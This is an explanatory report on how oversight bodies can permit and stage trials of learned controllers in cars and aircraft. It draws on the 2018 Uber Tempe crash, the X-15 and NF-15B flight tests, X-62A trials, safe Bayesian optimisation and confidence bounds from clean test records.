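| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
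| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. By the braking rule, with a 0.3-second delay and the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed, it needed about 34 metres to stop. The actual distance would have been somewhat longer because Uber also limited how suddenly the braking could build up. But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers also hadn't provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although safety drivers told the investigators that they routinely encountered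 such pedestrians.

When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second after recognising an emergency because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether, not to make it less severe. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact could have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 27 mph if the brakes had reached full force after 0.3 seconds.

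The Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate the system's performance. Even so, Uber removed an independent safeguard without fully replacing it, and the NTSB found that this increased the risk. Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on priorities for the brakes so that the two systems could run together.

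As a result, in the last 1.2 seconds only the safety driver could have braked hard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a test at the scene four days later, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres). The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but the investigators found that nothing had blocked the safety driver's view.

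The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but also described it as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber's rules required safety drivers to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, and banned phones. Uber had video of its drivers that could have shown whether they complied, but its managers reviewed it infrequently, usually after someone had reported a violation. They had identified 18 drivers who broke the phone rule in the previous year. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

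Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. The change also removed the colleague who might have noticed a driver watching television. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of road testing.

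Arizona had no process for reviewing applications to test automated cars, so no state official had to examine any of these decisions. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but the state still had no such process when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every applicant to submit a plan for managing inattentive drivers and preventing crashes, and that a group of experts assess the plan before the state grants a permit. An expert who considered Uber's braking design together with its change to one driver could have seen that the trial's safety depended on one person's constant attention.

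### How quickly people take over

A human supervisor also takes time to respond, usually much longer than a machine does. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies in which drivers took over from an automated car. The mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across the studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In a separate set of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, the mean for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

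If the delay in the braking rule is the average of 2.72 seconds, the car at 15 metres per second needs almost 60 metres to stop, compared with 23.25 metres with the automatic backup. This average is too optimistic for a permit, because many drivers take longer. Drivers tend to respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when busy with another task, especially a mentally demanding one.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving-simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h while participants did a memory task that kept their minds off the road. At a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into each automated drive, the car prompted them to take over when it was seven seconds, or about 194 metres, from a collision scene ahead. Each participant went through nine takeovers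 and was asked how much more or less time they would have liked.

*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) varied the warning time instead. The 37 participants in the final sample did visual tasks while the car drove itself, and received notice 4, 8 or 12 seconds before it stopped doing so. They saw a countdown and took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

In both experiments the car alerted the driver when it was time to act. In Tempe the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the previous alert had come more than 19 minutes earlier. The safety driver had to notice, unaided, a danger that the system didn't recognise. A person who expects a request to take over within a minute is probably also more alert than one who has driven the same loop dozens of times. But a trained safety driver with a foot above the brake may respond faster than a volunteer doing a memory task. Takeover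 times from a simulator are therefore a starting point, and the operator of a trial should measure the takeover times of its own supervisors.

### Supervising from a distance

If nobody is in the car, a remote supervisor may answer queries from its software or drive it over a data connection. In the Austin school-bus incident, the car had already stopped when the remote assistant gave a wrong answer, so the problem was the answer's accuracy more than its speed. An operator could test accuracy by showing remote assistants recorded scenes with known answers, including some that are easy to misread, and counting their mistakes.

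When a remote supervisor has to drive or brake, the connection adds to the delay. At 15 metres per second, each extra 0.2 seconds adds 3 metres to the stopping distance. The connection can also drop out. Because the car has to be able to stop safely by itself, a remote supervisor can't replace an onboard backup controller.

One remote supervisor may also look after several cars. Suppose a supervisor has ten cars and each needs help 5 per cent of the time. If the cars' problems are independent, then while the supervisor is helping one car, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine needs help too. The chance is much higher if a flooded road or a power cut affects many cars at once. A permit should limit the number of cars per supervisor and state what a car must do while it waits for help.

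### What a permit should require

The operator should test the monitor by causing faults on purpose, a method called *fault injection*. Waiting for the learned controller to make a dangerous mistake would take too long and would test only the mistakes that happened to occur. A scripted controller, like the one in the formation flight, avoids this because the crew know in advance which commands the filter has to correct. For a car on a closed course, the tests could include:

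| Fault | Response to require |
|---|---|
| The controller commands full acceleration towards a foam obstacle | The backup stops the car short of the obstacle |
| The camera keeps sending the same image | The monitor detects the frozen image and stops the car |
| The object detector loses sight of the obstacle | A different kind of sensor still triggers the brakes |
| The monitor loses power | The car stops without it |
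| Water reduces the grip of the tyres | The monitor triggers earlier |

The operator should run these tests on the actual vehicle at the highest speed the permit allows. If a test fails, the operator can lower the speed or repair the monitor, but should then repeat all the tests the change could affect.

Human supervisors need a similar test. On a closed course, the operator can make the car drift out of its lane or fail to brake for a dummy, without warning and late in the shift, and measure how long the supervisor takes to get the car under control. The permit's speed limit should be based on the slow results. Suppose the slowest of 20 safety drivers takes 4.1 seconds and can see 60 metres ahead on the test route. If the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s², it can travel at no more than about 42 km/h and still stop within that distance. During the trial, a camera should check the driver's attention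 in real time. Uber added such a system after the crash and went back to two people per car.

The operator should also count every intervention, whether by the monitor, the safety driver or a remote supervisor, and report the hours driven. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues suggest recording how long the backup was in control and how much it changed the commands. The operator can replay each intervention in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it, which helps separate real dangers from false alarms. The operator shouldn't reward safety drivers for a low count, because they might then hesitate to take over.

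The number of interventions matters because each one is a chance for the safeguard to fail. Suppose the monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the learned controller needs it twice in 100 hours, an unprotected failure occurs about once in 50,000 hours. If a new version needs it 20 times in 100 hours, an unprotected failure occurs about once in 5,000 hours with the same monitor. A count of zero can also mean that the monitor is broken.

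With this information, the oversight body could relax the rule that a permit covers only one version of the controller. It could let the operator install new versions without applying again, as the X-62A's team did between flights, provided the monitor, the backup and the trial conditions stay the same. The permit would also need to set a maximum rate of interventions. If a new version exceeds that rate, the operator should go back to the previous version until it finds out why.

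## Widening the tested conditions step by step

A learned controller that succeeds in mild conditions may still fail in harder ones. To find out, the operator has to test it in harder conditions, and the oversight body has to decide how much harder to make them each time. Flight testers solve the same problem with *envelope expansion*, extending the tested range in small steps from a well-understood starting point.

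*The Right Stuff for AI*, an opinion piece by former flight test engineer O'Connor, explains how testers gradually widen the tested conditions for a new aircraft. They start in the middle of the range that the designers expect to be safe, where they trust their models most. After taxi tests, the first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing. Later flights become more demanding until the aircraft has performed safely at the limits of its design. The results then determine the limits for ordinary pilots.

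### Predict, test and compare

Before each step, the engineers predict the result, as they did when testing the simulator. They continue only if the measurement agrees with the prediction. A safe result isn't enough, because if the machine behaves safely but unexpectedly, they have little reason to trust their next prediction.

Suppose the operator of the balancing robot raises the size of the push by 2 degrees at a time. As before, the robot hits the floor at 18 degrees, and the operator permits a prediction error of 2 degrees:

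| Push | Predicted peak tilt | Measured peak tilt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 6.0° | 6.2° | 0.2° |
| 7° | 8.4° | 8.9° | 0.5° |
| 9° | 10.8° | 11.9° | 1.1° |
| 11° | 13.2° | Not yet tested | |

Every error so far is within the limit, and the robot has never come close to the floor. But the error more than doubles at each step, so at 11 degrees it would probably exceed 2. The operator should stop here and find the cause.

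That search is easier if the operator has changed only one condition at a time. If the robot had also moved from carpet to tile, nobody could tell whether the floor or the push was causing the growing error. But this method can miss dangerous combinations. The robot might recover on tile with a full battery and on carpet with a half-empty one, yet fall on tile with a half-empty one. The operator therefore has to test combinations too, again starting with mild ones.

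This method works best when behaviour changes gradually, as the forces on an aircraft usually do. But a learned controller may respond very differently to two almost identical states, as Young and Pugeault's simulated walker did. O'Connor warns that if an AI system keeps learning, its envelope may keep changing. NASA's experience with two aircraft shows that testing can be more complicated when a controller changes its own settings.

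### The loss of X-15 flight 3-65-97

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968 and reached almost seven times the speed of sound. The third of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system called the MH-96, which changed its own *gain* (how strongly the control surfaces respond to a given input) but wasn't a neural network. In the other two, the pilot selected the gain. The control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so they need a high gain there, but the same gain can be dangerous in denser air.

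On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third aircraft on its 65th flight. The plan resembled those for its previous two flights, but the aircraft carried a probe on its right wingtip that had never operated at high altitude. NASA (2015) reports that the probe had caused no trouble at lower altitudes, so the programme considered it acceptable everywhere. The designers didn't know that the probe's commercial motor contained a high-voltage part, which could arc in thin air.

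Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight:

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The probe's motor starts arcing at about 90,000 feet, and the data sent to the ground become erratic |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for a flight computer and instruments |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft |
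| 3 min 18 s | Ground control tells him that he is a little high but in "real good shape" |
| 3 min 32 s | He says that the controls feel "squirrelly" |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

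Adams was killed. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the forces from the final oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he switched to manual control, and the oscillation would probably not have happened if he had. The adaptive system therefore contributed to the accident, but the electrical fault started it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident up to then to kill a crew member in a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

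The programme had effectively skipped a step. The aircraft had flown this high before, and the probe had flown before, but the aircraft had not flown this high with the probe. Barshi and colleagues blame managers, who did not require tests of such equipment in the conditions it would meet because they did not consider it critical to the flight. In a trial of a learned controller, the operator should treat a new sensor or payload as a changed condition and test it in mild conditions first.

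Ground control also had early evidence of a problem, because the aircraft's altitude and speed data disagreed with the radar from one minute after launch. A controller noticed, but the experiments continued. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the signs were clear. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's review, says that when things don't behave as expected, "you have to be willing to stand down". A written rule would have helped, such as one to abandon the experiments whenever two altitude measurements disagreed by more than a set amount.

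Engineers testing an adaptive controller also need to know the settings it has reached. Two flights at the same speed and altitude can have different risks if the gain is normal in one and near its maximum in the other. NASA's review used *describing function analysis*, a mathematical method already available in the 1960s, to understand the oscillation. Orr warns that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

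### A neural network on an F-15

In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks meant to help the pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft by adjusting its controls during flight. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes how the team simulated two kinds of failure. Software either made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards (small wings near the front) responded, or froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll.

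The team increased the difficulty in this order:

1. They flew the new controller across the permitted range of speeds and altitudes with the neural networks switched off.
2. They switched on the networks without simulating a failure.
3. They simulated the canard failure at eight levels, starting with the mildest.
4. They froze the stabilator in its normal position, then 2 degrees and 4 degrees away from it.

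Before the pilots judged how well the aircraft handled a failure, the team checked what happened when the failure and the experimental system switched on and off. They ruled out larger stabilator failures because a sudden return to the normal controls might have jolted the aircraft too much. During formation tests, the pilots also flew further from the other aircraft than usual to leave room for such a jolt.

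Freezing some control surfaces puts more load on the others, which can overload parts of the aircraft. The team therefore allowed only manoeuvres whose predicted worst load was within 70 per cent of the design limit. Most measured loads stayed below that, but a few on the ailerons reached 84 per cent. The margin was large enough to cover the prediction error, and the engineers used flight measurements to adjust their model.

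Other predictions were also wrong. The canard failures were less severe in flight than in simulation, which was harmless but gave the networks less to correct and made their benefit harder to measure. More seriously, the team had expected the stabilator failure to be mildest with the surface frozen in its normal position and worst at 4 degrees. But Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that, with the networks on, one of the two pilots experienced a roll oscillation when the surface was frozen in the normal position or 2 degrees away, and none at 4 degrees. The other pilot didn't experience it in any of these formation tests.

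Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a setting that fed roll motion into the pitch control. Another setting in the roll network could have compensated for this, and partly did in the 4-degree test. In the other two tests it stayed too small because the network ignored errors below a threshold that the roll errors never reached. The threshold was meant to stop the network from constantly reacting to small errors, so lowering it could have made the system too sensitive.

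The aircraft could therefore behave differently in the same test, depending on what its networks had learned from earlier flying. Operators of such controllers should record the settings throughout the trial and report them with each result. The records also help explain faults. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded settings into a simpler model, held them constant, and then changed individual settings to find the cause of a fault.

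The pilots adapted too. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), one pilot rated the aircraft 6 for large corrections and 5 for precise flying when he first flew it with the frozen stabilator. On a later flight with the same failure, he rated it 3 for both. Bomben and colleagues suggest also using guest pilots who fly the larger failures without practising on the smaller ones. This would show better how a pilot would cope with a sudden failure in ordinary service. The operator should still use experienced pilots for the first test of each failure, when the danger is least understood.

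NASA later chose a more limited form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A controller with fixed gains provides the basic control, and an adaptive part strengthens its response when the rocket strays too far from its intended motion and weakens it when there is unwanted oscillation. NASA tested this on an F/A-18 in 2013, flying more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's. A regulator can assess such a design more easily because engineers can still analyse its stability with established methods.

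### How the X-62A's tests became harder

The learned controllers on the X-62A, the modified F-16 from the previous section, first flew against simulated opponents. According to The Aviationist, all 12 flights in December 2022 used them, so a wrong turn could not cause a collision with the opponent. In 2023 the team moved on to mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. AFRL reports that they began with defensive manoeuvres and only later flew nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other.

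The team changed over 100,000 lines of software during these 21 flights, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a new version performs worse in a harder manoeuvre, the version or the manoeuvre could be responsible. An operator can distinguish these causes by first repeating a few earlier tests with the new version.

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin reported tests in which its own AI system flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles. The company had trained the system on billions of simulated missions, then ran it in a detailed F-16 simulator before it controlled the aircraft at over 100 test points. The test team also tried out software that monitors how closely such a system's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation, which could make comparing predictions with results much faster. The Aviationist notes that the order of the flights and the retraining is unclear.

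AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights in April 2026, using live data from an infrared sensor. Earlier tests had used simulated data, so this step exposed the controller to a real sensor's errors. The number of intercepts is encouraging, but an oversight body would also need to know how closely each one matched its prediction before allowing a harder step.

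### Calculating the next step

Testers usually decide how far to go at each step by combining calculation with judgment. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* uses a formula instead. Its algorithms search for good settings and are designed to avoid testing unsafe ones. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is an influential example.

After each test, a statistical model estimates the safety margin at every possible setting and how uncertain each estimate is. The algorithm uses a cautious estimate called the *lower confidence bound*, which the true margin is very likely to exceed. It allows a new setting s′ if some tested setting s satisfies

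ℓ(s) − L × |s′ − s| ≥ 0

Here ℓ(s) is the lower confidence bound on the margin at s, and L is the most the margin can change when the setting changes by one unit.

Suppose a learned controller has to stop a car in front of a foam obstacle on a closed course. The setting is the car's speed, and the margin is the gap left when it stops. At 10 metres per second, the lower confidence bound on the gap is 4 metres. The engineer believes that each additional metre per second reduces the gap by at most 1.5 metres. The highest speed that the rule allows is then

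10 + 4 ÷ 1.5 = 12.67 metres per second

### When the calculation goes wrong

**L is too small.** Suppose the engineer took the value of 1.5 from tests at 6 and 8 metres per second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so each equal increase in speed adds more distance than the last. Under the earlier braking rule (a delay of 0.3 seconds, then braking at 6 m/s²), the car needs 11.33 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 17.17 metres from 12.67, a difference of 5.84 metres. If the true margin at 10 metres per second is 4 metres and the controller always starts to react at the same distance, a car travelling at 12.67 metres per second will still be moving at about 17 km/h when it hits the obstacle.

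For speeds up to 15 metres per second, the braking rule gives an L of 0.3 + 15 ÷ 6 = 2.8. The first step then goes only to 11.43 metres per second. If the tests confirm the margins that the braking rule predicts, the next two limits are 11.79 and 11.87. The steps get smaller as the limit approaches the failure boundary at 11.88, and they never cross it. If L is unnecessarily large, the trial takes longer but remains safe.

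**Behaviour changes suddenly.** Suppose that above 11 metres per second the camera image blurs so much that the controller detects the obstacle 5 metres later. The margin drops by 5 metres at once, and even the corrected first step ends in a crash. Tests at lower speeds don't reveal this, just as the X-15's probe showed no sign of trouble before it reached thin air. Bench tests of the camera might reveal the problem, so the oversight body should ask for them before allowing the step.

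Conditions interact, so their separate effects on the margin cannot simply be added. At 10 metres per second, a slightly wet surface that reduces braking from 6 to 5 m/s² cuts the margin from 4 metres to 2.33. Raising the speed to 11 metres per second on a dry surface cuts it to 1.95. With both changes, the car would need 7 centimetres more than it has, whereas adding the two losses would predict 0.28 metres to spare. The difference arises because weaker braking adds more stopping distance at higher speed. A value of L for each condition must therefore hold across all the permitted values of the others. The number of combinations also grows quickly, and six conditions with ten levels each give a million.

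The measurements in the model can become outdated if the brakes wear or leaves cover the track. To check for such changes, the operator can repeat the test at 10 metres per second at the start of each day. If the margin is smaller than before, the higher speeds that depended on it are no longer approved until the operator retests them in steps.

### Learning unknown dynamics safely

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) proposes a method for systems whose response to commands is unknown and partly random. The algorithm learns how the system moves, how likely it is to stay safe and how likely it is to end up somewhere from which it can return to the start. A plan of commands is permitted if the lower confidence bounds on its probabilities of staying safe and returning meet the required levels. In each round, the algorithm chooses the permitted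 plan with the most uncertain estimates, runs it repeatedly and updates the estimates. It stops once the uncertainty is small enough for every permitted plan.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- At least one plan is known to be safe at the start.
- At least one plan is known to bring the system to a state from which it can return to its starting conditions.
- The system's behaviour changes smoothly with the commands, the time and the state.
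- The engineer can set an upper limit on how irregular the safety and return probabilities are.

The last of these serves a similar purpose to L. If the engineer doesn't know the limit, a deliberately high value keeps the method safe but slows it down.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, every plan the algorithm selects meets the safety requirement with high probability. They tested the method on a simulated object moving in two dimensions, with random disturbances that were strongest around one point. With strict safety limits, the algorithm explored fewer plans and predicted safety poorly across the whole range of plans. The mean squared error of its safety predictions was 0.70 when it allowed a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, compared with 0.002 when it had no safety limit. These errors cover plans from the whole range, including many that the cautious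 search never tried, so they don't show that the algorithm selected dangerous plans.

The 10 per cent limit applies separately to each moment of a run, so the chance of leaving the safe region at some point during the run can be higher. Even 10 per cent would be far too high for a trial near bystanders. The proof can also require many runs. For a sufficiently smooth system, the number of runs per plan grows with the cube of the number of rounds, so ten rounds would need 1,000 runs of each plan, ignoring constant factors. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave tests on real machines to future work, along with abrupt events such as those between pedestrians and vehicles.

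In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), Antonakis and Kraïem train a neural model on ordinary flight data and use its uncertainty to try to keep an aircraft within the conditions those data cover. The uncertainty rises quickly outside those conditions, and the method steers the aircraft back when the uncertainty exceeds a set multiple of its usual level. Engineers therefore don't have to define each flight limit by hand. They tested the method in simulation, and Antonakis and Kraïem acknowledge that the lack of theoretical safety guarantees currently prevents industrial use of this kind of learning. In a step-by-step trial, a rise in uncertainty would be a good reason to stop and check, but low uncertainty doesn't prove that the next step is safe.

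### Writing the steps into a permit

The permit should list the planned steps before the trial begins, because an operator who has just had a success may be tempted to take a larger one. For the car and the foam obstacle, the list could look like this:

| Step | Change | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 8 and then 10 m/s on a dry track | Every stopping gap is within 0.5 m of its prediction |
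| 2 | Above 10 m/s on a dry track, in steps calculated with L = 2.8 | As above, with a lower confidence bound of at least 1 m on the gap |
| 3 | Wet track, starting again at 6 m/s | As above, with measured grip in the prediction |
| 4 | A moving dummy in place of the fixed obstacle, starting again at 6 m/s on a dry track | As above, with no late detections |

The operator can decide on small increases within a stage if the results meet the written conditions. The oversight body should make any decision that would expose more people or make a failure more harmful, such as moving from the track to a public road. At each of these decision points, called *stage gates*, the body reviews the evidence from one stage before allowing the next.

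Someone who doesn't depend on the experiment's success should have the authority to stop a run. During X-15 flight 3-65-97, the team kept pursuing its scientific objectives when it should have put returning the aircraft to a safe state first. After a stop, the operator should explain why the result differed from the prediction, correct the prediction and repeat the last successful step before going further. If a condition mattered more than expected, the operator may have to go back several steps and test it separately.

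## What a clean test record proves

At a stage gate, the operator will often present a test record with no failures. A dangerous controller can pass a short series of tests by luck, so the oversight body has to work out which failure rates the record makes implausible.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the balancing robot has recovered from ten pushes out of ten. If p is the probability that it falls after any one push, and the pushes are independent, the probability of N recoveries in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent:

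(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For ten pushes, p is 25.9 per cent, so a robot that fell after one push in four could have produced this record. For larger N, the bound is close to 3/N, so 100 clean pushes give about 3 per cent and 1,000 give about 0.3 per cent. If the robot falls once, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and the operator needs 58 per cent more pushes to support the same claim.

Statisticians call this a 95 per cent confidence bound. It means a robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean the robot is 95 per cent likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew about the robot before the tests.

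### California's mileage thresholds

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires manufacturers to drive 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. If a light vehicle completes 50,000 miles without a given kind of event, the bound excludes only rates above about one event in 16,700 miles. For a heavy vehicle with 500,000 clean miles, that threshold is about one in 167,000.

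Human drivers do far better than that. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for 2013. For deaths, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. The last column applies the 3/N rule to these rates:

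| Event | Average distance between events, human drivers | Clean miles needed to exclude a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 480,000 miles | 1.4 million |
| Reported injury | 1.3 million miles | 3.9 million |
| Death | 91 million miles | 272 million |

A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have a 35 per cent chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. A car that killed people a hundred times as often as human drivers would have about a 95 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

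California's thresholds therefore set a minimum amount of experience and do not prove safety. They are still useful because a fault that appears every thousand miles will almost certainly show up within 50,000. Most of the argument about rarer events has to come from the safety case, which the state also requires. When a safety driver is present, the crash record reflects the car and the driver together, so it is even weaker evidence about the car.

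### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for deaths, using the 2013 rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths. If the fleet's true rate equalled the human one, it would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years.

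Fortune (2016) quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is true for deaths, but her own report finds that a few million miles could be enough for crashes and injuries if the cars performed perfectly.

Later data support the distinction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a comparison over 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles, in which the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 per cent below the human benchmark and that of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent below. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

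These results are strong evidence about safety in the cities and conditions where Waymo drove, provided the human benchmarks are comparable. Comparable benchmarks are difficult to produce because people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the human rate from 190 crashes per 100 million miles to 382. If an operator has to report every scrape, its cars can look worse than human drivers who don't.

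Waymo's cars reached a total of 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving them, that would still be less than 275 million miles. The total also covers more than one controller, because Waymo changed its software during those miles, including in the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus fault.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound doesn't account for anything engineers learned before the trial, including from proofs, bench tests and simulations. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge in its *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. The calculation then updates those probabilities as results come in.

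Nobody can justify a complete prior over the failure rate. An engineer may have good grounds for 80 per cent confidence that the robot falls at most once in 10,000 pushes, but no grounds for saying how the remaining 20 per cent is spread over the higher rates. Choosing a convenient distribution adds assumptions that a record without failures contains too little information to correct.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the part of the prior that the engineer can defend. It then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that part. Suppose the operator wants to claim that the robot falls at most once in 1,000 pushes. The worst case puts the probabilities here:

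- The 80 per cent goes on a rate of exactly one in 10,000. Any lower rate would make a clean record more likely, so the record would support the claim more strongly.
- The 20 per cent goes just above one in 1,000. A robot with that rate breaks the claim, but less obviously than one that falls more often, so a clean record is least able to rule it out.

After 1,730 clean pushes, a robot of the first kind had an 84.1 per cent chance of producing the record and a robot of the second kind had a 17.7 per cent chance. The probability that the claim is true is then at least

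(0.8 × 0.841) ÷ (0.8 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.177) = 0.95

Under the zero-failure bound, the operator would need almost 3,000 clean pushes to make the same claim. But the reduction comes entirely from the prior. With a prior confidence of only 10 per cent, the operator would need about 5,700 pushes, more than with no prior. No number of clean pushes can support a claim stricter than one in 10,000, because the engineer gave no reason to believe the rate is lower than that.

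*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies the method to RAND's question. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

An oversight body should therefore examine the prior at least as carefully as the test record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. This is hard for learned controllers because they have a short history. Even a small doubt about a safety analysis can greatly increase the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an analysis that puts the chance of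 a mishap at one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred, the overall chance is about one in a thousand.

### A short first period, then a longer one

At a stage gate, an oversight body decides whether a controller will be safe for the next few months, and seldom has to decide about the controller's whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use conservative Bayesian inference to answer the question about the next few months in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

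In one example, a decision maker is 80 per cent confident that a car causes at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, so the risk from a car that meets this target is practically zero over a short trial. The decision maker wants at least a 90 per cent chance that each extension of the trial will pass without a mishap.

Suppose one car completes a month without a mishap, and the question is whether to allow k times as much driving. Let y be the chance that a car that misses the target would get through the first month. The chance that the extension will also be clean is then

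(0.8 + 0.2 × y¹⁺ᵏ) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × y)

The worst value of y lies in the middle, because a very dangerous car would probably have had a mishap already and a slightly flawed one will probably get through the extension too. For k = 3, the worst case is a car with a 61 per cent chance of a clean first month. Even then, the chance of a clean extension is about 90 per cent.

The operator may therefore run three cars in the second month. If that month is clean, nine cars can run in the third, which brings the total to 13 vehicle-months. Three times that amount, 39 vehicle-months, would let the nine cars continue for another 4.3 months. A fleet of 100 cars would use up the same allowance in about 12 days, so a permit should limit the distance driven as well as the time.

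Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior confidence needed for other choices:

| Size of the extension, compared with all clean driving so far | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| Three times | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Ten times | 86% | 93% | 99% |

The method appeals to an oversight body mainly because it makes the size of each risk explicit, but the risk can still be large. A 10 per cent chance of a mishap may be acceptable if the likely mishap is a dented bumper, but hardly if it is a death. The first month is riskier still, because there is no record yet and the decision maker can rely only on the prior 80 per cent. The measures described earlier for limiting harm therefore matter most during that month.

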